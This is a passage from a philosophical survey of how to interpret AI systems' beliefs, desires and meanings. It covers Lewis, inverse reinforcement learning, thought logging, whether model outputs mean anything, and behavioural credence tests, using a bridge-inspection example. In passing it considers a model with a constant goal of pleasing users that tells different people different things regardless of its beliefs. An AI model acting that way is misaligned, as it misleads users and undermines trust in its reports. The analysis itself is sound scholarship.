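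Suppose the speaker's preferences give "Ashford is safe" a desirability of 2 and "Ashford is not safe" a desirability of −8, on a scale where anything already certain has 0. One of the two sentences is certain to be true, so the average of their desirabilities, weighted by the speaker's credences, must be 0. If *p* is the speaker's credence that Ashford is safe, then 2*p* − 8(1 − *p*) = 0, which gives *p* = 0.8. The interpreter can calculate this without knowing what "Ashford" or "safe" means, but she does need to recognise the speaker's word for "not". Davidson argued that she could use the pattern of the speaker's preferences among compound sentences to identify a connective meaning "not both", which can be used to define "not", "and" and "or". Once she has the speaker's credence for every sentence, she looks for the events that raise or lower it, and uses charity to find meanings as before.

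The calculation assumed that the preferences had already fixed the numbers 2 and −8. Elliott (2023) notes in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Jeffrey's basic conditions on preference do not guarantee a single set of probabilities and desirabilities. Uniqueness requires stronger conditions, which real people's preferences need not meet.

### Lewis's six constraints

David Lewis replied to Davidson in a paper called "Radical Interpretation" (1974). He supposed that the interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what happens in his brain, and asked how these facts could determine Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. Lewis proposed six constraints on the answer:

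- *Charity.* Karl believes and desires what he ought to. More exactly, some shared way of learning from evidence, and some shared basic values, would lead both to our attitudes given our lives and to Karl's given his.
- *Rationalisation.* Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, they make raising it a good thing to do.
- *Truthfulness.* Karl's language is one in which he generally tries to say what is true and expects the same of others.
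- *Generativity.* A finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the truth conditions of his sentences.
- *Manifestation.* Karl's beliefs, as he would put them in his own words, normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- *The triangle.* Karl's belief has the same content whether we state it in his language or in ours.

In Lewis's preferred method, the interpreter first uses charity and rationalisation to work out Karl's attitudes from his evidence and behaviour, and then interprets his language. This order allows her to recognise acting. If Karl says on stage that a bridge is unsafe and then drives home across it, she can infer from the drive that he thinks it is safe, and treat the line as performance. She has much less evidence about the attitudes of a language model that only answers questions, because nearly all its behaviour is text that she has yet to interpret. She has more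 if the model plans routes or operates software.

### Five misreadings of Lewis

Lewis thought that beliefs are inner states that cause behaviour, and that a state counts as a particular belief because of its typical causes and effects in creatures of the same kind. Many philosophers read him as saying that to have a belief is simply to behave in a certain pattern. Elliott traces much of the confusion about Lewis's theory to the 1974 paper, which Lewis later called "too behaviouristic". On Lewis's view, Karl might believe that he is a fool even if the best interpretation of Karl alone would not include that belief, because he is in the state that has the belief's typical causes and effects in other people. It is unclear what the kind should be for a language model. An interpreter could compare one conversation with other runs of the same weights, or one model with others, and a state might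 have different typical effects in each group.

Lewis's later work combines charity and rationalisation into a single principle of *fit*, so it is a second misreading to treat charity as a test of beliefs against evidence and rationalisation as a separate test of attitudes against behaviour. Put simply, a state counts as a given set of credences and values only if, for any evidence the subject might receive, including evidence that never arrives, the resulting behaviour would be the best available given the updated credences and the same values. In Elliott's example, Karl is afraid of clowns partly because he would run from a red nose and silly shoes, even if the circus never comes to town.

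Critics have also objected that Lewis must establish what Karl sees, and what options Karl thinks he has, before interpreting his beliefs. Elliott replies that the interpreter can work out all of these together. For example, a state that round objects usually cause is a good candidate for the experience of something round, but a weaker one if it never leads Karl to act as though something round were there.

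Lewis required only that the correct interpretation give a person the imperfect rationality that people ordinarily expect of one another, not that it make the person as rational as possible. He also did not think that an interpreter could infer preferences from choices and then calculate beliefs and desires from the preferences alone. Elliott explains that the choice Karl would make between two options shows his current preference only if facing those options would not change his beliefs or desires.

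### Trading probability against value

Suppose the engineer tells the model that a detour carries a penalty of some number of points, and watches whether it sends a lorry over the bridge. On the *likely-failure interpretation*, the model gives the bridge a probability of 0.5 of failing under the lorry and counts failure as a loss of 10 points. On the *severe-failure interpretation*, the probability is 0.25 and the loss is 20 points. The expected loss from crossing is 5 points on both interpretations (0.5 × 10 and 0.25 × 20). On both, the model should take any detour with a penalty below 5 points and refuse any with a higher one, so varying the penalty can't show the engineer which interpretation is right.

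She learns more if she changes the evidence, as the principle of fit suggests. She gives the model a new inspection report, of a kind three times as likely for a bridge that would fail as for one that would hold. By Bayes' rule, the probability of failure rises from 0.5 to 0.75 on the likely-failure interpretation, and the expected loss from crossing becomes 7.5. On the costly-failure interpretation, the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and the expected loss becomes 10. The engineer then offers a detour with a loss of 9. The likely-failure interpretation predicts that the lorry will cross, while the costly-failure interpretation predicts that it will take the detour.

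The model sends the lorry across. A defender of the costly-failure interpretation can keep the probability of 0.25 by changing the values they attribute to the model. Suppose the model counts the cost of a detour double if the bridge would have failed, and at two thirds if the bridge would have held. A detour cost of 9 then counts as 18 in the first case and 6 in the second.

| | Likely failure | Costly failure, adjusted |
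|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure before the report | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Expected loss from crossing | 5 | 0.25 × 20 = 5 |
| Expected loss from the detour | 9 | 0.25 × 18 + 0.75 × 6 = 9 |
| Probability of failure after the report | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss from crossing | 7.5 | 0.5 × 20 = 10 |
| Expected loss from the detour | 9 | 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 6 = 12 |

Both interpretations now predict the crossing. After the report, every expected loss in the right-hand column is four thirds of the loss beside it, so the options rank the same. If the defender adjusts the value of every other outcome in the same way, no further evidence or other choice will distinguish the two interpretations.

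The adjusted interpretation attributes a strange preference to the model, since a lorry on the detour burns the same fuel whether or not the bridge it avoided would have held. Lewis expected that many rival interpretations would fit equally well, and added principles of *humanity* to choose between them. These principles favour attitudes that we would find reasonable in someone who had lived the subject's life, and count against any that we would find unintelligible, such as a basic craving for a saucer of mud. They would favour the likely-failure interpretation here. But a language model's history consists of training on text and rewards, and it is harder to say which preferences would be reasonable given that history.

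### Why simplicity does not break the tie

Complexity may not be a sufficient reason to exclude the adjusted interpretation. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that a general preference for simple explanations will not identify what an agent wants. They discuss *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program observes behaviour and tries to infer the goals behind it.

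Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by three things. A *policy* gives the action the agent takes in each situation. A *reward function* gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, according to how much the agent wants it. A *planner* turns any reward function into a policy, and contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with a policy if the planner produces that policy when given that reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so the observer cannot learn more by watching the agent for longer.

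Any reward function whatever is then compatible with the policy, because some planner ignores its input and always produces that policy. Such freedom is common when a problem comes with no assumptions, and researchers usually respond by favouring simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They then construct three degenerate pairs. If the policy is to take the detour when the file mentions a crack and the bridge when it does not, these are:

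| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Produces this policy whatever the reward | 0 for every action |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action the policy takes, 0 for any other |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action the policy takes, 0 for any other |

Under the first pair, the agent wants nothing. Under the second, it wants to do exactly what it does and never makes a mistake. Under the third, it hates everything it does and always chooses the worst option.

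No compatible pair can be much simpler than these three. A program for any compatible pair can produce the policy by running the planner on the reward function, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into one of the degenerate pairs. A similar trick reverses the agent's goals by changing the sign of every reward in a sensible pair and having the planner change it back before planning. The new pair produces the same behaviour and is about as simple, but it describes an agent that wants lorries to fall into rivers and plans very badly.

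These results hold for programming languages in which the extra operations are short to write, as Armstrong and Mindermann think they would be in any reasonable language. They also conjecture that the pairs people would consider sensible are more complex than the degenerate ones, and support this with evidence about human irrationality. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to include the size of every such bias. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so the policy alone may not determine which planner is sensible.

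The theorem concerns goals and has no separate term for belief. Armstrong and Mindermann mention false beliefs as one reason why people plan badly, which makes them part of the planner. Adding beliefs as a third unknown would allow even more combinations that fit the behaviour, because a planner can ignore beliefs as easily as rewards. But this would still concern only what behaviour reveals. An interpreter who can look inside a model could find that it compares predicted outcomes before choosing a route, which would count against the planner that ignores its input. Reversed goals would be harder to rule out, because picking the option with the highest score is the same as picking the one with the lowest score after the sign of every score is changed.

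People do routinely judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and call these *normative assumptions*. Lewis's constraints are examples. An agent that always chooses what it hates most fails even his modest standard of rationality, so he can reject the third pair without claiming that it is complicated.

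### Solving from computational facts

Lewis did not think anyone could carry out his task for Karl, because nobody knows enough about a person's brain. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the task is more realistic for AI systems, because researchers can know nearly everything about a neural network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. He proposes to start from these computational facts and relevant facts about the system's environment, and solve for its *propositional attitudes*. These are attitudes, such as belief, desire and credence, towards propositions, such as the proposition that a bridge is safe. Knowing which concepts are active in the system is not enough. Activity related to war, for example, could belong to a belief that a war has begun or to the goal of starting one.

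Chalmers's main challenge to researchers is *thought logging*, building a second system that lists a model's attitudes as they change. In his chess example, the log records the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A complete log may be impossible, because a system that believes one proposition arguably also believes endless others that follow from it. Chalmers therefore suggests recording only active judgements or the most important attitudes. A fuller version would add the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

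Deriving a log of a model's attitudes from its computation requires a theory of what its internal states represent. Chalmers finds two kinds of principle in most existing theories. *Information principles* say that a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, which may be those of training or evolution. A pattern of activations that occurs when the model reads about weak bridges, and rarely otherwise, is a candidate for representing weak bridges. *Use principles* say that what a state represents depends on what it causes. If strengthening the same pattern makes the model send lorries on detours, that also suggests it represents weak bridges. According to Chalmers, information principles work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while use principles handle abstract concepts better but often leave the content indeterminate.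 Many theorists therefore combine the two. A theory that relied only on correlations would still allow the permuted reading of the bridge language.

Some philosophers deny that AI systems have the kind of mind that belief requires. Chalmers suggests that researchers can avoid this dispute by defining *generalised* propositional attitudes. In this sense, a thermostat can represent that the room is at 60 degrees and have the goal of bringing it to 70. He still expects AI systems to act in ways that would achieve their goals if their beliefs were true, because he thinks acting this way is part of having beliefs and goals.

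### Whether a thought log can be unique

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 philosophy and psychology conference, objects that thought logging is subject to the indeterminacy Quine and Davidson described. Several incompatible sets of attitudes may satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well. The log would then have no single sequence of beliefs and desires to recover, and its contents would depend partly on the interpreter's earlier choices. The abstract concludes that researchers must either give up the view that interpretation fixes attitudes or justify stricter constraints.

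In the lorry example, one log might record a credence of 0.5 that the bridge will fail and a loss of 10 if it does, while the other might record a credence of 0.25, a loss of 20 and the odd preference about detours. A log could avoid the conflict by recording only the expected loss of 5 from crossing, but then the engineer would not know whether to correct the model's priorities or its opinion of the bridge.

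Chalmers could answer in several ways. His information principles draw on internal states and their causes, so he need not hold that the best interpretation of behaviour fixes attitudes. In the lorry case, researchers might find one internal quantity that changes with each inspection report and influences many different decisions, and another that changes only with the value of the cargo. These would be natural candidates for credence and value, and their sizes might favour one log. He can also accept the demand for stricter constraints, because he expects researchers to refine concepts such as belief and desire as they study AI systems. Or he can allow that only some entries are indeterminate. The objection is strongest against a complete log with exactly one correct version, whereas Chalmers asks for at least partial progress. The abstract raises the possibility of indeterminacy, but it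 gives no example of an AI system with two equally good logs and doesn't show how much indeterminacy there would be.

### Interpretationism and language models

*Interpretationism* is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its sufficiently complex behaviour, whatever is going on inside it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models qualify. They use Robert Stalnaker's account, which defines belief and desire in terms of each other. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. A model could therefore represent bridges accurately and still have no beliefs about them, if its behaviour were too disorganised to promote any goal.

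One might doubt that a system that only produces text can act at all. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some models control robot arms, and that a person whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs and desires. They also cite a study in which models played bargaining games, including the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. GPT-3 offered more if it had previously played the responder, while GPT-4's offers did not change. Coding agents provide stronger evidence, because they divide a task into parts, write and test code, and revise their plans when something fails. An interpretationist would naturally describe this behavior in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions.

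Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless call the evidence inconclusive. An agent takes its goals from the user's instructions, and many agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones, so they do not build up lasting beliefs. Pre-training, fine-tuning and instructions all influence what the agent does, and its apparent goals may be a mix of competing tendencies.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious problem. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's behaviour a lot, which makes it hard to attribute to the model a single goal that it pursues in different ways. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or there may be a single agent with a constant goal, such as pleasing the user, which says different things to different people whatever it believes.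 The second reply explains the varying answers by attributing a different desire to the model, so its beliefs can stay stable, just as the costly-failure interpretation kept the same probability by changing what the model valued.

Goldstein and Levinstein recommend testing how a model's strategies in games change when researchers vary the prompt. If a strategy stayed the same across many wordings, that would support attributing to the model a goal that lasts beyond one conversation. If it changed each time, the result would fit a series of short-lived agents, one agent adapting to what each user seems to want, or a system too disorganised to have beliefs and desires.

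## Whether a model's words have their ordinary meaning

On all three readings, a model's sentences mean something, though on the shifted-meaning reading some of the words have an unusual meaning. Some philosophers hold that a language model's sentences have no meaning.

### Sentence meaning and system meaning

The *sentence meaning* of an output is what its words mean in the language they belong to. Its *system meaning* is what the system means by it, if anything. In people the two usually match, but a slip of the tongue can make them differ. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) imagine a speaker who intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "Rats" instead. He would lose the point in a trivia contest because his sentence is about rats and is false, even if everyone can tell that he meant cats.

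Evidence for one kind of meaning may therefore tell us little about the other. The engineer could establish that "Ashford is not safe" is an ordinary English sentence without showing that the model means anything by it. A photocopier can reproduce the same sentence from an inspection report without meaning anything. She could also find a representation of Ashford as unsafe inside the model without showing that its sentence means that Ashford is unsafe, just as the contestant's thought about cats did not put the word "cats" into his sentence. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, makes a similar point about parrots, whose brains may represent things even if the words they utter have no content.

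### The argument that outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that an expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions, and that language models do not have intentions of the right kind.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their support for the first premise with an ambiguous sentence. "A bat is stuck in the window" can be about a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment. Suppose that Sita sees something in the window, mistakes it for the animal and says the sentence. Her listeners can see that the object is sports equipment, so they naturally take her to be talking about equipment. On their interpretation, what she said is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge it false. If that is right, her intention helped to determine what "bat" meant,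 even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently.

The same reasoning applies to pronouns and to words such as "tall", since a boy can be tall for a five-year-old and short for a human being. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend it to every word, because a string of letters could belong to any number of possible languages, and something about the speaker must determine which one she is using. The speaker's intention need not be conscious. Sita may count as intending the animal sense of "bat" simply because her concept of the animal led her to say the word.

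To support the second premise, they point out that developers train models to predict tokens. Engineers also train the same kind of network on protein data and brain scans, and in each case the network calculates only with numbers. They add that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat is meant, so the vector cannot determine what the word refers to.

This last claim is true only of the first step in the computation. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that current models start with a fixed vector for each word and then repeatedly adjust it according to the surrounding words. "Bank" ends up with one vector in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about money. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still make the more general point that any set of vectors has many possible interpretations, but so does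 any set of patterns in Sita's brain. They need to explain why her concepts can refer to animals and the model's vectors cannot, and their explanation depends largely on the claim that training gave the model information only about tokens.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not deny that people learn from chatbots. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the model answers that a bat is a mammal that can. The user assumes that "bat" refers to the animal because only then is the answer relevant. In their terms, the word has *ersatz meaning*, which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text.

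### Meaning without intentions

Stone and Stojnić agree that we have strong reasons to think chatbots lack communicative intentions. But they reject the premise that words need such intentions behind them to have their ordinary meaning, whether a person or a machine produces them.

Stone and Stojnić start from psychologists' models of speech. A speaker's concept activates an entry in a mental dictionary, and some of the activation spreads to related entries. The most active entry is selected and determines the word. Someone who wants to say "tennis racket" occasionally says "tennis bat", because the entry for "bat" was more active. He has uttered the word "bat" without intending to, so Stone and Stojnić conclude that the selected entry determines which word he uttered. On their account, an entry belongs to a particular English word because of its history, which goes back through other speakers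 to the person who coined the word. A word selected in this way has its ordinary meaning whatever the speaker intended.

Sita intended to talk about the animal and presumably also selected the entry for the animal. Her statement can therefore be false on both accounts, so her case does not decide between them. In slips of the tongue, the intention and the selected entry differ, and the usual judgement favours Stone and Stojnić's account. But people who make slips do have intentions and know the language. Their slips show that a speaker need not intend the particular word he utters. Extending this point to a system with no intentions at all takes a further argument. Stone and Stojnić offer a comparison with a chess program, whose outputs count as chess moves although it does not intentionally follow the rules.

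They also argue that rules of language determine what pronouns refer to. In "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her", people hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, even after the speaker explains that she meant Thatcher.

Language models have patterns of activations instead of dictionary entries. Training pushes the vectors for "racket" in one direction when words like "tennis" and "serve" are nearby, and in another when the nearby words are "din" and "banging". Stone and Stojnić cite studies that found distinct word senses inside models. Their account therefore includes an empirical claim. They accept that it may occasionally be false, when a faulty output contains a different word from the one it appears to contain, or no word at all.

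### Meaning inherited from human text

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explore the idea that a model's text gets its meaning from the people who wrote its training data. Text has *basic* meaning when an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions produces it, and *derivative* meaning when it inherits its meaning from such text. If a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", a photocopy of the page also refers to Shakespeare, even if the page was copied by accident. Lederman and Mahowald use the name *bibliotechnism* for the view that language models, like photocopiers, are tools for passing on human knowledge and have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own.

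The obvious difficulty is that models write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald answer it by comparing two simple programs. The first copies single words at random from human text. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole is accidental and means nothing. The second takes a human sentence and swaps the name, giving "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false, but it is meaningful because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. They suggest that language models preserve *intelligibility*. A string is intelligible if someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language. As a rough test, a model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text, but would produce gibberish if it were trained on gibberish.

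Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with English*, an imaginary language that has the same syntax as English but very different meanings. A model trained on English* text with the same statistical patterns would plausibly learn the same weights and give the same outputs. They conclude that models are not sensitive to intelligibility at all. However, a photocopier would also produce identical copies from an English page and an English* page, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning. Lederman and Mahowald could say that the two copies inherit different meanings from their sources, and that the outputs of the two models do too. The disagreement is then about whether a process that composes new sentences can preserve meaning as copying does.

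### Communication chains and designers

Saul Kripke argued that a speaker can refer to Einstein while knowing nothing true about him, because the name reached the speaker through a chain of earlier speakers that leads back to Einstein. According to Wheeler's *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Steffen Koch extends this account to language models, which he thinks pick up names from internet posts and use them to refer to the same people. Kripke also required each new speaker to intend to use the name for the same bearer, so Koch's extension works only if models have such intentions or names can be passed on without them.

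Wheeler denies that models join such chains. He argues that training uses posts only as data about which words follow which, much as a researcher might count how often "and" appears in philosophy books while ignoring their content. Part of his evidence is the description ChatGPT gave him of how it works. This is weak support, because a model can reproduce published descriptions of language models without observing anything about itself.

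Wheeler instead traces reference to the designers. A thermostat has no intentions, but when it displays 70.3°F it displays a truth, because its makers designed it to do so. A bank's automatic e-mail to "Samuel" refers to one particular customer even if no employee has him in mind. He argues that ChatGPT's designers similarly intended it to give true and relevant answers, and that their success gives its sentences truth values.

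Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams might build the same model, one to measure the probability of sentences and the other as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful text. Stone and Stojnić distinguish chatbots from form letters, whose designers decide what the letters will say. Nobody decides in advance the content or wording of a chatbot's reply.

### Treating the text as fiction

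Mallory accepts that chatbot text is literally meaningless but denies that its users must be confused. In his view, they play a game of make-believe in which the text is the speech of a fictional character. He draws on Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which an object can serve as a prop whatever its maker intended. For example, an actor playing Brutus could use a banana as the knife that stabs Caesar. Make-believe can also teach people about the real world. Someone can learn where the town of Crotone is by being told that it lies on the arch of the Italian boot.

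Mallory's account differs from the role reading, in which the model's words have their ordinary meaning and belong to a character that the model plays. In Mallory's account, the words have no literal meaning, and the user is the one who pretends.

Mallory's proposal is partly a claim about human psychology, so evidence about users can count for or against it. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary watched him develop ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that answered people's statements with questions. She then asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusional thinking, but Mallory thinks she was imagining a conversation. Learning how the program works should trouble a user who believes it understands her, but not one who is only imagining that it does. The secretary already knew that ELIZA was a program, which favours Mallory's interpretation. He has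 more difficulty explaining people who sincerely call a chatbot's answer true and would deny that they are pretending.

### When a model invents a name

Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it cannot have inherited that reference, because the task succeeds only if nobody used the name for him in the training data. Reference is even harder to explain when a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names the parts, because those parts did not exist before the model drew them.

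Lederman and Mahowald consider whether human intentions could supply the reference, and find a problem with each source:

- People who rate outputs during fine-tuning cannot be essential, since models without this training would probably do the task well enough.
- Designers' intentions face the objection about the two teams.
- The user's intentions would be missing if a random process happened to generate the same prompt.
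- Readers' interpretations would make too much meaningful. If a frog croaked only before rainy nights, and its croak sounded like "rain", people could learn from it, but the croak would not be a word.

They conclude that bibliotechnists face a serious problem. One response, with which they have some sympathy, is to deny that the invented name refers. Another is to accept that models have intentions, which interpretationists can do if attributing intentions to a model explains its behaviour well. They count the problem as some evidence that models have intentions.

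Stone and Stojnić think the name can refer without any such intention. They imagine a friend who plays the same game with Paul Barras in mind, but misremembers the history and describes Robespierre. They think the friend's text is still about Robespierre.

The table shows what each account implies. The entries for Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Mallory, Koch and Wheeler apply their general views to this example.

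| Account | What "Marion Starlight" refers to |
|---|---|
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Nobody, though readers may pretend that it refers to Robespierre |
| Mallory | Literally nobody, but Robespierre within the make-believe |
| Bibliotechnism | Nobody, unless some human intention supplies a reference |
| Interpretationism | Robespierre, if the best explanation of the model's behaviour is that it intends him |
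| Stone and Stojnić | Robespierre, because the text describes him |
| Koch | Nobody through a chain, since the name has no earlier users |
| Wheeler | Probably Robespierre, if the designers' aim of true answers extends to new names |

Asking the model "Who is Marion Starlight?" would not decide between these accounts, because all of them are compatible with the answer "Robespierre". If it answered "Paul Barras", an interpretationist might conclude that it had intended Barras and got the facts wrong, while Stone and Stojnić could still say that the text was about Robespierre. A long series of answers would be more informative about system meaning. Lederman and Mahowald say that if the model contradicted itself on every topic, interpretationists would deny that it has any beliefs.

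### Which disputes evidence can settle

The evidence, described neutrally, consists of the strings a model produces, its activations and weights, and its training history. Some of the claims above make different predictions about this evidence. If a model's activations never distinguished the two kinds of bat, Stone and Stojnić would have much less reason to say that the model selects one word rather than the other.

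Agreement about a system's outputs and mechanism does not settle whether meaning requires intentions. Stone and Stojnić imagine three systems that produce the same dialogue. One relies on hidden human workers, another stitches together retrieved passages, and the third is a neural network. They count all three dialogues as meaningful. Someone who thinks meaning requires the producer's own intentions could agree with them about every output and mechanism, but would accept only the first dialogue as meaningful without further argument. The English and English* models raise a similar problem, since they have the same weights and outputs and differ only in where their training text came from. The two sides have to argue from judgements about human cases, such as Sita's bat and the slip about rats.

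The engineer can estimate a risk without deciding whether the model's words have their ordinary meaning. If the model outputs "not safe" for exactly the bridges with a recorded defect, the share of those bridges that are weak is the same whether its sentences are sometimes false, true in a shifted sense or, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold, neither true nor false. She can also test whether the output depends on strength or on recorded defects without deciding whether it means anything. But if the sentences are meaningless, she should treat them as instrument readings rather than testimony.

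## Behavioural tests of what a model believes

Suppose the engineer has established that "safe" has its ordinary meaning and now wants to know how confident the model is that Ashford is safe. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes three methods that researchers use to estimate a model's credence: asking the model for a percentage, asking it the same question many times and counting the answers, and reading the probability it gives to the token "Yes". When the engineer tries all three, the model reports 95% confidence, answers "Yes" 88 times out of 100, and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.73.

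### Why the three methods can disagree

The gap between 88% and 0.73 could come from the *temperature*, a setting the user chooses. The network gives every token a score, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities. At temperature *T*, the probability of a token with score *x* is e^(*x*/*T*), divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. If "Yes" scores one point more than "No" and all other tokens are negligible, "Yes" has a probability of 0.73 at a temperature of 1, 0.88 at 0.5 and 0.62 at 2. The engineer would get 88 answers of "Yes" if she read the probability at a temperature of 1 but ran her hundred trials at 0.5.

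Software often samples from only the most likely tokens, which can distort the count further. One common method keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, that set contains only "Yes", so the model would answer "Yes" every time.

Keeling and Street suggest avoiding both distortions by using the temperature from training, typically 1, and sampling from all the tokens. But the share of trials that produce a given one-word answer then approaches the token's probability as the trials increase, so a match between the two doesn't provide independent confirmation. Keeling and Street also find no explanation of why either number should reflect a credence about the bridge.

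The model could have reported several numbers other than 95%, and Keeling and Street conclude that a single report is unreliable. Averaging many reports would reduce the noise but would not show where the numbers come from. Researchers call reports *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the claims given 80% confidence are true. Some of the researchers quoted by Keeling and Street acknowledge that a model could achieve this by imitating a well-calibrated person. Calibrated reports would help the engineer to plan, but they are consistent with both the role reading and the belief reading.

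Token probabilities raise a different problem, because a credence concerns a proposition and several tokens can express the same answer. Suppose the engineer asks "Is Burton safe?" and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50, "Sure" 0.10, "No" 0.20, "Probably" 0.12, "Unsure" 0.05 and irrelevant words 0.03. Keeling and Street consider three rules for getting a credence from such numbers and reject all three.

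| Rule | Credence that Burton is safe | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.50 | "Sure" means the same but does not count |
| Total for "Yes" and its synonyms | 0.60 | The matching total for "No" is 0.20, so the two credences do not add up to 1 |
| Total for "Yes" and its synonyms, divided by the total for all yes and no words | 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 | "Probably" and "Unsure" also express attitudes but do not count |

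There is no obvious way to combine a probability of 0.50 for "Yes" with one of 0.12 for "Probably", because "probably" already expresses a degree of confidence. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences, but they find the evidence inconclusive. They warn that even if models have credences, the usual methods may measure something else.

### Reworded questions and coherent answers

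The engineer could ask "Is Ashford safe?" and then "Is it true that Ashford is safe?" in separate conversations. If the model believes that Ashford is safe, it should answer "Yes" both times, assuming the new wording changes neither the question nor the role the model is playing.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, show how much small changes of format can affect models' answers. They put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options, and had the models reply either with an option's number or with its full text. All five models changed some answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between the 15 countries in the survey data. The temperature was 0, so random sampling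 is an unlikely cause. These questions mostly concern attitudes and values, and a model that is unstable on those could still be steady on factual questions, such as whether a bridge has cracked bearings. Still, researchers should try other formats before reporting a model's opinion from one.

Coherence checks compare answers to different questions. The model's credences that Ashford is safe and that it is not safe should add up to 1, and its credence that Ashford and Burton are both safe should not exceed its credence that Ashford is. If the model reports 0.7 for "safe" and 0.4 for "not safe", the two numbers are not the credences of a coherent believer, but the engineer can't tell whether the model lacks a stable credence or has one but reports it badly. People's stated probabilities often break these rules too.

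If a model's probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 1, the model may have subtracted the first from 1 to get the second. Asking for them in separate conversations prevents this, because the model cannot see its earlier answer. Coherent probabilities then suggest a common source in the weights, though that source could still be the model's estimate of what an inspector would say. Coherence also does not test what the model means by "safe", since the probabilities would add up to 1 even if the model took "safe" to mean "has no recorded defects".

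### Moore's paradox as a test of assertion

Treating a model's answer as evidence of belief assumes that its assertions are connected to its beliefs. Zheng and colleagues examine whether models understand this connection in other speakers. In their experiment, Robin either asserts or reads aloud a sentence of the form "*p*, but I don't believe that". Philosophers call the absurdity of such sentences Moore's paradox, after G. E. Moore.

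Zheng and colleagues chose 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", from candidates that another language model had generated. They turned each into a coherent sentence ending in "but that's okay", a Moore's sentence ending in "but I don't believe that", and a contradiction ending in "but it isn't". They tested eleven models with downloadable weights, from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without a reasoning trace. They asked the models whether what the speaker, Robin, said made sense. Every model except Haiku with reasoning ranked the coherent sentence highest, Moore's sentence in the middle and the contradiction lowest, as people do.

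The models had not merely memorised a string of words, because paraphrasing the second half of the sentence, or inserting other material before it, generally did not make the sentence more acceptable. Having Robin read the first half from a worksheet raised acceptance by the 53 and 40 percentage points reported earlier. In a control, Robin was in the same classroom but said "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which was not on her worksheet. Acceptance of this sentence fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. The models were therefore responding mainly to which words Robin was reading, not to the classroom.

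Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reached these judgements by reasoning about the speaker. They described 12 situations that differed in the facts, Robin's evidence, her beliefs and what she was doing. Each model rated how likely Robin was to say various sentences in each situation. Separately, it rated how likely she was to be in each situation, given what she had said. A listener who reasons about speakers should not infer that a speaker is in a situation where the listener thinks she would never say that sentence.

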